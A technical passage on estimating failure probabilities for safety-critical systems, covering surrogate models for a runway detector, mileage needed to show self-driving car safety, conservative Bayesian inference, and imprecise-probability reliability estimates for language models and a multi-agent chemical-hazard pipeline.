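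1. Draw a complete function from the fitted process. It agrees with every test but takes its own course between them.
2. Find the inputs where this function predicts failure, and add up their probability under D. This gives one possible value of p.
3. Repeat this a thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

The result is a credible interval for p. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) calls this kind of second-order uncertainty a "probability of a probability". Drawing whole functions matters because the surrogate's errors at neighbouring inputs tend to be correlated. Treating those errors as independent would make the interval too narrow, as it did with Zhao and colleagues' cells.

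The average of the drawn values can differ from p̂. Suppose the surrogate gives a 4% chance of failure to each input in a region that makes up a tenth of D. The region adds 0.004 to the average but nothing to p̂, which counts only inputs where failure is at least as likely as success.

For the runway detector, the surrogate's settings would have to change first. The published formulas give each detection a score of about −115 and each miss +115, but the kernel's standard deviation for a score before testing is only 0.9. This doesn't affect the mean prediction, because the kernel's scale cancels out. But functions drawn from the process would differ from the mean by only one or two points, so nearly all of them would have the same failure set. The interval would therefore be extremely narrow even if the tests had established very little.

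*Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* (Sorokin and Rao, 2023) derives an interval without drawing functions. The error in p̂ can't exceed the share of D that the surrogate misclassifies. The fitted process gives the expected value of this share, ē. Because the share is never negative, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its mean, so p is within 20ē of p̂ with at least 95% probability. If ē were 0.001 for the runway detector, the interval would run from 0 to about 0.026. This method is cautious, since the true error in the paper's experiments was usually at most a tenth of the limit.

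Both kinds of interval assume that the real system behaves like a function drawn from the process. *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024) warns that such models are commonly misspecified, which can make their intervals much less reliable. The runway detector doesn't fit the model exactly, because its scores take only two values. Sorokin and Rao also caution that their results depend heavily on the kernel and its settings.

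### A failure pocket between the tests

To see how much the kernel matters, suppose that testers space their tests 0.2 apart along a single input and the system passes all of them. Each pass has a score of −1, and the standard deviation of the score before testing is 1. Halfway between two tests, a process with the same type of kernel predicts a mean score of −1/cosh(0.1/ℓ) with a variance of tanh(0.1/ℓ). The chance of failure there is the probability that the score is above 0.

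| Length scale ℓ | Mean score | Standard deviation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.99 | 0.33 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | −0.95 | 0.57 | 5% |
| 0.1 | −0.65 | 0.87 | 23% |
| 0.05 | −0.27 | 0.98 | 39% |

The test results are the same in every row. An analyst can estimate ℓ from the results instead of fixing it in advance, but a long series of passes tends to produce a large estimate, and the results don't show whether there is a small region of failures between the tested inputs.

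Suppose the runway detector has such a pocket, perhaps because a road lines up with the edge of the runway when the aircraft is in a particular position. The pocket is 0.1 degrees by 0.1 nautical miles, centred on 3 degrees and 1 nautical mile. It makes up 0.39% of D, so it would raise p from 0.0058 to 0.0097. If the 333 exploration tests are evenly spread, they are about 0.26 apart, and the chance that one of them lands in the pocket is about 14%. The other 666 tests may not help, because they concentrate on failures and boundaries that the program has already found. With 999 random samples from D, the chance that at least one lands in the pocket is 98%.

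An even smaller pocket at the same position, measuring 0.016 degrees by 30 metres, would account for the entire failure probability of one in 10,000 that the requirement allows.

### From the simulator to real approaches

The surrogate predicts a miss on a share of 0.0058 of the assumed approaches. The failure rate in service could differ because the surrogate mispredicts the simulator runs, because real camera images differ from simulated ones, or because real approaches differ from the assumed D. The point estimate includes no margin for any of these. A credible interval computed from drawn functions would cover only the surrogate's error in predicting the simulator, and only if the kernel is suitable.

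To check the simulator, Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative selection of the safe test points and comparing the results with the simulated ones. The failure probability with real images is at most the simulated probability plus the share of inputs on which the two outcomes differ. If 100 randomly chosen flight points all agreed with the simulator, the rule of three would limit that share to 3%, which is five times the estimate. Limiting it to 0.0001 would take about 30,000 points. Durand and colleagues set aside 3,488 real images for certification, but report neither a failure rate on them nor a measured difference between simulated and real images. The 3,488 images also come from only nine flights, so they are far from independent.

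Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate depends largely on the assumed distribution D, and they recommend learning D from flight data. A fitted surrogate, like a saved list of proved boxes, can be reused with a new D, but its predictions may be poor for inputs where the old D led to few tests.

The sale to Joby shows how D can change. The Air Current reported that the deal left out the contracts of Xwing's cargo airlines. Durand and colleagues had used those airlines' airports to choose training images. Joby's air taxi also takes off and lands vertically, so descents near 3 degrees may not be typical for it.

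The two inputs also leave out weather, time of day and differences between runways. Moss and colleagues say the method could include such conditions, but the tests would then be spread much more thinly. With six inputs, an even grid of 333 exploration tests would cover fewer than three values per input.

### Fewer runs or fewer assumptions

The surrogate is clearly better at finding failures. It gave Xwing's developers 571 examples to study, compared with about six from plain sampling. It may also be the only practical option when each run is slow. Sorokin and Rao give the example of a simulation that takes ten minutes per run. Measuring a probability of 0.001 to within 10% by plain sampling would then take about two years.

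Simulated images probably take much less time to test. At ten seconds each, the 17,000 runs needed to measure the detector's p to within 10% would take about two days, which seems short for a certification claim. The result would not depend on any assumption about neighbouring inputs.

Testers can also combine the two methods by using the surrogate to map the failures, then drawing fresh random inputs from the part of D that it predicts to be safe. If they test 3,000 of these inputs and all pass, then with 95% confidence less than 0.1% of that part fails, whatever kernel the surrogate uses. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) combines them differently. It uses the surrogate to choose where to sample and real runs to calculate the estimate, but the samples can still miss a pocket of failures that the surrogate predicts to be safe.

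## Self-driving vehicles and the prior on the failure rate

A simulator can produce thousands of runway images in a few days, but the most direct evidence about fatal crashes comes from real roads, where deaths are rare per mile. In 2013, motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND Corporation, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their fatality rate is no higher.

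*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) treats every mile as an independent trial with the same failure probability p. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that p is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile would take 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would require observing about 96 deaths. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, that would mean 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

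Less severe failures are much easier to test. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a self-driving vehicle matches that rate. For reported injuries, it would take about 4 million miles.

The argument predates self-driving cars. In 1993, Butler and Finelli and, separately, Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing could not establish the reliability that some critical software needs. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) summarise the problem of "ultra-high reliability", where the requirement is so strict that supporting it with failure-free operation alone would take infeasibly long. Supporting a limit of one failure in a billion hours, for example, would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation.

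### What 271 million miles can show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That total is almost equal to RAND's figure, but it does not settle the question about deaths.

Waymo does not claim that these miles were free of fatal crashes, and does not report them separately. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The units also differ, since RAND counts people killed and Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

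The mileage supports a strong claim about serious injuries but a much weaker one about a rarer kind of failure. The figures imply about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. With 3 crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is about 0.029 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21.

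Waymo also collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers. That fits Kalra and Paddock's main point that a company could not drive enough miles *before* releasing its cars to the public.

### Stating only part of a prior

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Zhao and colleagues point out that many cars have a simple backup system that can stop them safely. If the backup does not rely on machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods, which may justify some confidence in the car before any road test.

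An ordinary Bayesian calculation would need a complete prior on p, whose shape nobody can justify in detail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* instead asks the assessor for a single statement,

Pr(p ≤ e) = t,

where e is a target failure probability and t is the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the system meets it. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The method looks for the one that gives the least support to the claim that p is at most b, a looser limit than e, after n trials without a failure.

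The worst prior is easy to find:

1. The probability t has to lie at or below e. A clean run is less likely at higher failure probabilities, so it does least to support these values if they all sit exactly at e.
2. The remaining 1 − t lies above e. Any part of it between e and b would make the claim true and raise the confidence in it, so the worst prior puts none there.
3. Above b, the values that a clean run does least to rule out are those just above b, so all of the remaining probability goes there.

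Only two possible values are left. The system passes n trials with probability (1 − e)^n at one and (1 − b)^n at the other, and Bayes' rule gives

confidence in p ≤ b = t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − b)^n].

Suppose a system undergoes 3,000 tests, with a target failure rate of e = 0.0001 and a claimed limit of b = 0.001. A system at the target passes all of them with probability 0.741, and a system at the limit does so with probability 0.050. Passing all 3,000 tests therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by about 15, whatever the value of t.

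| Prior confidence t in the target | Worst-case confidence after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 3,270 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 830 |

A uniform prior gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit, because it puts nearly all of its probability on high failure rates that 3,000 tests without a failure easily rule out. The worst-case prior concentrates the probability of exceeding the limit on rates just above it, which the tests are least able to rule out.

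The table gives the lower end of the *envelope*, the range of answers from all the priors that fit the assessor's statement. The upper end is always 100%, because the remaining probability could also lie between e and b. An assessor who can rule out some of these priors can narrow the envelope by stating a further belief.

### Fewer miles, at a price

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to RAND's question, with a target fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets this target needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million miles. RAND's 275 million corresponds to a prior confidence of about 50%.

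The reduction of more than 200 million miles comes entirely from the prior confidence, which is a very strong belief. Demonstrating the target itself by road testing would take about 27 billion miles without a death. The belief would have to be based on the design of the backup system and on experience with similar systems, including how often engineers later found dangerous faults in systems they had verified in the same way. A backup that reliably stops the car does not help when stopping is dangerous or when the car fails to notice a problem.

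A co-author of the 2020 paper conceded in a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims are still hard to prove and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

The formula also can't support a claim stricter than the target. If b is below e, the assessor's statement allows all the prior probability to lie above b, so the worst-case confidence is zero after any number of tests. Claims just above the target require many tests. With t = 0.5 and e = 0.0001, showing that p is at most 0.00011 takes about 294,000 failure-free tests, compared with about 27,000 by the rule of three.

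### No prior is the worst for every question

An assessor might want a forecast of the probability of failure on the next use instead of confidence in a limit, and this changes which prior is worst. After 3,000 clean tests with t = 0.5 and e = 0.0001, the highest possible forecast is 0.00019. The prior that produces it puts the remaining probability at a failure rate of 0.00053. The forecast would be lower if that rate were higher, because the clean tests would make this part of the prior too unlikely to matter much, or if it were lower, because each unit of probability would add too little.

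Zhao and colleagues warn against using the worst prior for one question to answer another, because any error is then optimistic. If an assessor puts the remaining probability just above 0.001, as in the previous calculation, the forecast is 0.00016 instead of the correct worst case of 0.00019. Using the worst prior for the forecast to calculate confidence in p ≤ 0.001 is a worse mistake. Under that prior, p is either 0.0001 or 0.00053, so confidence is 100% even before the first test, while the correct worst case after 3,000 clean tests is 94%.

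### After a failure

Engineers of nuclear protection systems restart their tests after a failure, but a company with cars on the road will often want to keep its earlier miles in the calculation. With k ≥ 1 failures in n trials, the probability of the results is proportional to p^k(1 − p)^(n − k). This is tiny if p is extremely small, so a failure is evidence against such values of p.

This changes the worst prior. The probability t may move from e down to the smallest value of p that the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile for fatalities, since a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect. Without a floor, one failure would reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of later successes would restore it.

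In the running example with t = 0.5, reaching 95% confidence in p ≤ 0.001 takes 3,270 tests if none fails. With one failure, it takes about 9,900 tests if the floor is one in a million and about 16,800 if it is one in a billion, compared with about 4,740 under the standard confidence bound. The floor makes this much difference even though the assessor may have chosen it only as a technicality.

Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatal crash, just enough for 95% confidence, and then has one. With Zhao and colleagues' floor, the formula requires about 1.5 billion more miles. After 43 deaths, their method requires 79 billion miles to support a rate 20% below the human one, while a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion. They defend the difference on public safety grounds, but much of it comes from allowing for the possibility that the car is about ten million times safer than human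 drivers, which few assessors would seriously expect.

### Logs that omit the kind of failure

A log may record that a system failed without recording how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies this problem for a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements. The monitor either allows each plan or intervenes. A *false positive* is an unnecessary intervention, such as braking for no reason, and a *false negative* is a dangerous plan that the monitor allows.

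If the monitor allows a plan, analysts can usually judge that decision from what happened next. If it intervenes, for example by braking, a safe outcome does not show that the intervention was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had carried out the plan.

Salako and Muhammad imagine a log of 50,000 decisions, all made by one version of the software under one set of conditions, such as driving at similar speeds on dry city streets by day. The log contains two false positives and two false negatives. A coarser log of the same decisions would record four failures without distinguishing the two types.

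Their four theorems extend the worst-case formula to both kinds of log. Two cover logs that record whether each failure was a false positive or a false negative, and two cover logs that don't. If P is the probability of a false positive and Q is the probability of a false negative, the total failure probability is P + Q. Within each pair, one theorem uses a floor on P + Q, and the other uses separate floors on P and Q. In all four, the worst prior again has only two points. One is the monitor least likely to produce the log among those that meet the target, and the other is the monitor most likely to produce it among those that miss the required limit.

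The results for the four cases are as follows:

- If there are no failures, all four theorems give the same confidence, so nothing is lost by ignoring the kinds.
- If the log omits the kinds, further successes can restore the confidence after a failure, and relatively few may be enough.
- If the log includes the kinds and there are separate floors, further successes can also restore it, but the number needed may be far larger. In one of their examples, a single failure comes after about 9 × 10¹¹ successes. Restoring 95% confidence then takes about 10¹³ more, a thousand times as many as with the coarser log.
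- If the log includes the kinds but there is only a floor on the total, one failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero permanently.

The imaginary log shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that an assessor is 50% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 0.0001, assumes that each kind of failure has a probability of at least one in a million, and wants to claim that the total is at most 0.0005. The theorems then give:

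| What the log shows for 50,000 decisions | Worst-case confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Four failures, kind unknown | 94% |
| Two of each kind | 94% |
| Three of one kind, one of the other | 88% |
| Four of one kind, none of the other | 0.8% |

Salako and Muhammad's split of two false positives and two false negatives happens to give a result that agrees with the coarser log. But if all four failures had been false positives, the coarser log would still have given 94%, while the detailed log would have given less than 1%. The assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor whose failures are nearly all false negatives. Such a monitor would produce about five false negatives in 50,000 decisions and almost never a false positive, so four false positives and no false negatives would be strong evidence against it. The coarser log omits this evidence, and searching for the worst prior cannot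 recover it, because the search uses only the data the assessor supplies.

Their remedy is to calculate the worst-case confidence for every split that the coarser log allows and use the lowest, which here is 0.8%. This relies on a correct count of failures, and it gives a result above zero only if there is evidence for separate floors.

Salako and Muhammad's description of claims from coarse logs as "dangerously optimistic" needs qualification. For any fixed prior, the confidence from the coarser log is the average of the confidences from all possible splits of the failures by kind, weighted by the probability of each split. The coarser log is therefore not biased for an assessor who cannot find out the kinds. It is misleading when someone could have recorded the kinds and did not, or when a reader takes the 94% as a minimum that would still hold after the four failures were examined more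 closely.

### Trials that depend on each other

Successive miles have the same weather, traffic and software, so a fault in one mile may well recur in the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this with a second unknown, the probability Λ that a trial fails if the previous one failed.

Suppose that a system fails in 0.1% of trials overall, but a failure follows a failure with probability Λ = 0.9. Failures then come in runs of ten on average, with long gaps between the runs. The chance of 3,000 clean trials is about 74%, compared with 5% if the trials are independent. Those 3,000 clean trials are about as informative as 300 independent ones, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.001 to about 0.01. In general, n trials are equivalent to roughly n(1 − Λ) independent trials.

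A clean run gives no direct information about Λ, because it has no failure that another could follow. The assessor has to get a limit on Λ from elsewhere, perhaps from earlier versions of the system or from knowledge of how long difficult conditions last.

Salako and Muhammad check for this in their analysis of the monitor. They use a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each outcome depends only on the outcome before it, and ask the assessor how confident they are that the trials are independent. If the assessor has any doubt, the worst-case confidence first rises with the number of clean trials and later falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean run eventually becomes more surprising for a system that meets its target than for a bad system in a long easy stretch.

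The check is most useful for finding out how long a run without failures can get before independence becomes the main issue. It assumes that conditions stay constant and that each trial is affected only by the outcome of the one before it, but winter weather can affect thousands of trials in a row.

### New roads and new software

RAND's figures also assume that the cars drive on a representative mix of roads. When *Driving to Safety* came up on a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that the test miles must cover the same range of conditions as human driving, with the same frequency.

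Crash rates vary widely by location. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks for location, but it notes that none of its current cities has appreciable snowfall, so even a very large number of miles in those cities would give no direct evidence about driving in snow.

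Software updates cause a similar problem, because each update changes the failure set F. Waymo combines crashes from all its releases, arguing that splitting the data would leave too few miles for each and that recent miles make up most of the total. Combining them works for measuring the effect of the service so far. But if a release has driven only 20 million fatality-free miles, those miles alone give an upper bound of about 15 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 14 times the human rate.

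To use the older miles as well, Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for a second statement: a confidence φ that the failure probability after the change is no higher than before. The same method works for a new city and a new version. With m clean trials before the change and n after it, and with g = t + φ − 1, the worst-case confidence in the limit b after the change is approximately

g(1 − e)^(m+n) / [g(1 − e)^(m+n) + (1 − t)(1 − b)^(m+n) + (1 − φ)(1 − b)^n].

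The three terms in the denominator stand for three possibilities: the system exactly meets the target before and after the change, it is just above the limit both times, or it was almost perfect before and is just above the limit now. The formula requires g to be positive; otherwise the worst-case confidence is zero.

Suppose that the assessor starts with 90% confidence in the original target and the car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles before the change. These are the new miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers:

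| Confidence φ that the change did no harm | New fatality-free miles | Miles needed if the old ones are ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 69 million |
| 99% | 19 million | 79 million |
| 80% | 170 million | 194 million |

The last column uses g as the prior confidence that the changed car meets the target. A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the required driving. With a 20% doubt, the old miles reduce the required driving by only about 24 million miles, so they lose most of their value.

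More clean tests of the old version can even lower the worst-case confidence in the new one. In the example with e = 0.0001 and b = 0.001, suppose that t = 0.9 and φ = 0.99, and that the new version has not been tested. The worst-case confidence in it is 98% after 3,000 clean tests of the old version, but 82% after 30,000. The longer record makes it more probable that the old version was almost perfect, and under the worst prior, the update did harm in exactly that case.

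Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case. It follows from the two statements, but few assessors would lose confidence in an update because its predecessor did well. They probably also believe that an update to a nearly perfect system is unlikely to make it much worse. To use that belief, they would have to state it and support it with evidence, for example by running both versions on the same recorded situations.

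### Why a falling trend is not enough

Companies that frequently update their software can instead point to a trend in its failure rate. During tests, a human safety driver sometimes has to take over, which is called a *disengagement*. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted *software reliability growth models* to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. These models extrapolate failure rates as developers improve a program. Zhao and colleagues recommend them for planning further tests.

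The 2020 paper argues against using disengagements to decide whether a car is safe. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, but they depend on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when there is no danger, and an inattentive one fails to take over in a dangerous situation that happens to end well. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less closely, which would reduce disengagements without making the car safer.

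The trend also describes past updates, but the decision is about the latest one, which may have raised the failure rate even if nine updates out of ten reduce it. The model's forecast won't reflect such an increase until failures start to occur. Zhao and colleagues would accept the forecast as the prior statement in conservative Bayesian inference, provided that the model's past high-confidence predictions had proved correct. Researchers have rarely checked such predictions at the confidence levels a safety claim needs.

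## Language models whose usage is uncertain

People use the same language model to write programs, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. Its failure probability depends on how often it is given each kind of task, and testers usually have only a rough idea of that mix. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, propose a method called HIP-LLM for this situation. It estimates a failure rate for each kind of task, weights each rate by that task's share of use, and repeats the calculation for a set of priors.

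### How one group of tasks informs another

HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and divides each domain into groups, such as coding in Python and coding in C++. Groups in the same domain require similar skills, so failures in one group raise the estimated failure rates of the others.

Suppose that a group has f failures in n tests and that the groups in its domain fail at an average rate μ. A second number, ν, describes how closely the groups resemble each other. The estimate for the group is then

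(f + νμ)/(n + ν),

as if the testers had run ν extra tests with the domain's average result. With μ = 0.05 and ν = 20, ten tests without a failure give 1/30, or about 0.033. If the rest of the domain does badly and μ is 0.30, the same ten tests give 6/30, or 0.20. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the two estimates are 0.001 and 0.006, because the group's own results now outweigh the domain average.

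In practice, nobody knows μ or ν, so HIP-LLM gives each a prior distribution and updates it with the results from every group in the domain. Results from one domain, such as coding, do not change the estimate for another, such as law. The overall failure probability is the average of the groups' failure rates, weighted by their shares of use, as in the weather example.

### A set of priors

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues think that assessors can rarely justify a single prior, so they allow many. They explain the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. Under a Beta(α, β) prior, the posterior mean for the probability of heads is (3 + α)/(10 + α + β). If α and β can each be anywhere from 1 to 3, the envelope for this mean runs from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which seems to be a slip.)

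The default set of priors for language models is very broad. It includes priors under which a domain's expected failure rate is 8% and others under which it is 92%. The average of ν can be anywhere from 0.04 to 25 extra tests. The program picks 160 priors per domain from this set, computes the posterior for each and reports the lowest and highest results. A sample of 160 can miss the most extreme priors, so the reported envelope may be slightly too narrow. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by deriving the worst prior exactly.

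### Four models on four benchmarks

The main experiment used two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, with a fresh session for every task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no real usage log, so they set the shares of use mostly by benchmark size, which they warn against doing for a real deployment. The table restates their results as failure rates, and the last row weights these rates by the usage shares.

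| Tasks | Share of use | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (basic Python) | 3% | 56% | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| DS-1000 (data science in Python) | 12% | 51% | 58% | 51% | 52% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 41% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| RACE-H (school reading tests) | 44% | 18% | 45% | 16% | 14% |
| Weighted failure rate | 100% | 20% | 32% | 19% | 19% |

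Usage matters most for GPT-4o, because its failure rates on the two reading benchmarks differ so much. GPT-4o fails on about 13% of reading tasks if RACE-H makes up 10% of them, and on 41% if RACE-H makes up 90%. For Sonnet 4.5, the same change raises the failure rate only from 11% to 15%.

However, the published results contradict each other. According to the text, all four models have an expected success rate of 80% to 87% on the next task, and GPT-4o ranks second. But the published failure rates and usage shares give GPT-4o an expected success rate of only 68%, which would rank it last. If the 45% for RACE-H is the error, GPT-4o's expected success rate probably doesn't depend on usage as strongly as it appears to.

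### What the method assumes to be independent

HIP-LLM treats the failure rates of different domains as independent. If a model's weakness in careful reading affects both coding and law, the method understates the uncertainty in the overall rate, because errors in the two estimates are less likely to partly cancel out than independence implies. Assessors who suspect a shared weakness can place coding and law in one larger domain.

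The method also assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently once the failure rates are known. This is plausible for separate sessions but not for long conversations or agents that carry out many connected steps, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude both. To see how much memory matters, they put 300 BoolQ questions to a model in a single session and then recalculated the envelopes with success rates of 94.0% and 94.5% in place of 91.5%. The envelopes moved smoothly, which they take as a sign of robustness. But the recalculation changes only the success rate and doesn't account for dependence between answers, which makes 300 answers less informative than 300 independent ones.

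### Nine substances, ten runs each

*More Agents, More Reliable?* applies HIP-LLM to a system that shows this problem clearly. A pipeline of language-model agents takes a chemical substance and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. The last agent reads these statements from images of the agency's web page. The study tests three versions of that agent, built on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and a majority vote that keeps each statement reported by at least two of them. An answer counts as correct only if it contains exactly the statements on the agency's page.

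The study ran each model ten times on each of nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. Three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons. The study assumes that the two substances with a single hazard statement make up 20% of use and the seven with more make up 80%. For the vote, it calculates the probability that at least two models fail on the same substance, assuming that they fail independently, and adds a probability of 0.001 that the voting step fails.

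| System | Failed runs | Failed substances | Envelope if runs count | Envelope if substances count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0 of 9 | 0.0005–0.036 | 0.004–0.335 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 1 of 9 | 0.082–0.126 | 0.119–0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 3 of 9 | 0.339–0.377 | 0.327–0.564 |
| Majority vote (calculated) | – | – | 0.036–0.062 | 0.048–0.407 |

The results for substances with a single statement show how one group affects the other. No model failed on any of these substances, but the upper ends of the envelopes are 0.076 for GPT-5-mini, 0.115 for Gemini and 0.137 for Qwen, mainly because the models performed differently on the other seven substances.

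### Repeated runs and distinct inputs

The envelope for the vote is 0.026 wide if each run counts as a separate test and 0.358 wide, almost 14 times as wide, if each substance does. According to the study, the effective number of tests is between 9 and 267.

The results suggest that it is close to the lower end. Qwen failed on all ten runs for three substances and on none of the runs for the other six, so the nine repeat runs on each substance added nothing to the estimate of how many substances it gets wrong. All seven of Gemini's failures came from a single substance. The repeated runs show that the models are consistent, but a user with a new substance needs to know how often the models fail on substances they have not been tested on.

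By the rule of three, 90 independent tests without a failure would put GPT-5-mini's failure probability below about 3.3%, with 95% confidence. Nine such tests put it below 28%. Even the 28% bound assumes a random sample of substances, but the study describes its selection as ad hoc.

The same distinction matters when judging whether the models share mistakes. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, but this is very weak evidence that they tend to make different mistakes. If their failures were independent, both models should have failed on about three runs, and the chance of no overlap would be only about 2% if every run counted as a separate test. However, Gemini failed on one of the seven substances with several statements and Qwen on three of them, so the chance that they fail on different substances is 4/7, or 57%.

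When substances are treated as the evidence, the study also cannot show whether the vote is better or worse than GPT-5-mini alone. GPT-5-mini looked better when runs were treated as the evidence, because the two envelopes barely overlapped.

### An uncertain usage mix

The 20% and 80% shares are an assumption of the study. It also gives a formula for estimating such shares from a usage log, but does not apply it. The formula comes from the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. A Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to several shares that add up to 1, and a Dirichlet prior works like s imaginary log entries that the assessor divides among the groups. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) describes the model as the set of all Dirichlet priors with a fixed s, and argues that no single prior can express ignorance. (An even split, for instance,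 gives a group a share of 1/2 or 1/3 depending on whether the assessor lists two groups or three.)

Suppose that M real entries include m from a certain group. If none of the imaginary entries belong to that group, its expected share is at its lowest, and if all of them do, it is at its highest:

m/(s + M) to (m + s)/(s + M).

If s = 2 and four of the 20 substances in a log have a single hazard statement, the share is between 4/22 and 6/22, or 0.18 and 0.27. If 40 of 200 substances do, the share is between 0.198 and 0.208.

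The choice of s strongly affects estimates from short logs. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) reports that analysts typically use s = 2, but this choice is controversial. In the paper's example, estimates for kinds of failure that had never occurred fell towards zero too quickly.

The formula would be awkward to apply to the hazard pipeline because the two groups depend on the number of statements on the agency's page, which is part of what the pipeline is supposed to find. The study suggests instead sorting a log by something visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule.

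The study varies the share of substances with a single statement from 0.05 to 0.35 instead of estimating it. This widens the vote's envelope from 0.026 to 0.038. The increase is small because the vote's failure rates for the two groups differ by only roughly 0.04. In the published figures, the rate is between 0.001 and 0.034 for substances with one statement and between 0.044 and 0.069 for the others. Moving 15% of use from one group to the other therefore changes the overall rate by about 0.006. This happens at both ends of the envelope and adds 0.012 to its width.

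Counting substances instead of runs adds 0.33, nearly 30 times as much. For this pipeline, testing more substances would reduce the uncertainty far more than collecting a usage log. A usage log could help more for a model with thousands of test results and very different failure rates between groups, as the published figures for GPT-4o suggest.

The voting step is another source of uncertainty. The study assumes that it fails 0.1% of the time. If it failed 5% of the time, the envelope would be 0.083 to 0.108, and the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

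### Why the envelope is not a credible interval

Both ends of the study's envelope are posterior means, so the envelope shows how much the best estimate depends on the prior, but not how far p could be from that estimate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* states that the envelope leaves out sampling uncertainty.

Qwen failed on 30 of 70 runs for the seven substances with several statements, and the envelope for its failure rate is 0.423 to 0.437. Even if all 70 runs were independent, a 95% credible interval under a uniform prior would be about 0.32 to 0.55, which is 17 times as wide. The envelope is narrow because, with 70 results, the choice of prior has little effect on the estimate.

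The shares from the imprecise Dirichlet model need the same caution. For 4 entries out of 20, the model gives a share of 0.18 to 0.27, but the exact 95% confidence interval is 0.06 to 0.44.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on artificial data with a known failure probability of 0.414. With 1,900 test results and the correct usage shares, the posterior medians ranged from 0.418 to 0.426, which excludes the true value. The ranges for two less accurate sets of usage shares also excluded it. They recommend using the pessimistic end of the range as a worst-case estimate, which seems wrong, since an ordinary 90% credible interval for the same data reaches 0.451.

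HIP-LLM can also report a range that includes sampling uncertainty, from the lowest 5th percentile under any of the priors to the highest 95th percentile. In the same test, this range was 0.390 to 0.455 and contained the true value. This range is the better choice for a cautious limit. The published results for larger samples are less useful, because two of the three ranges of medians lie entirely outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible.

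### Clustered standard errors

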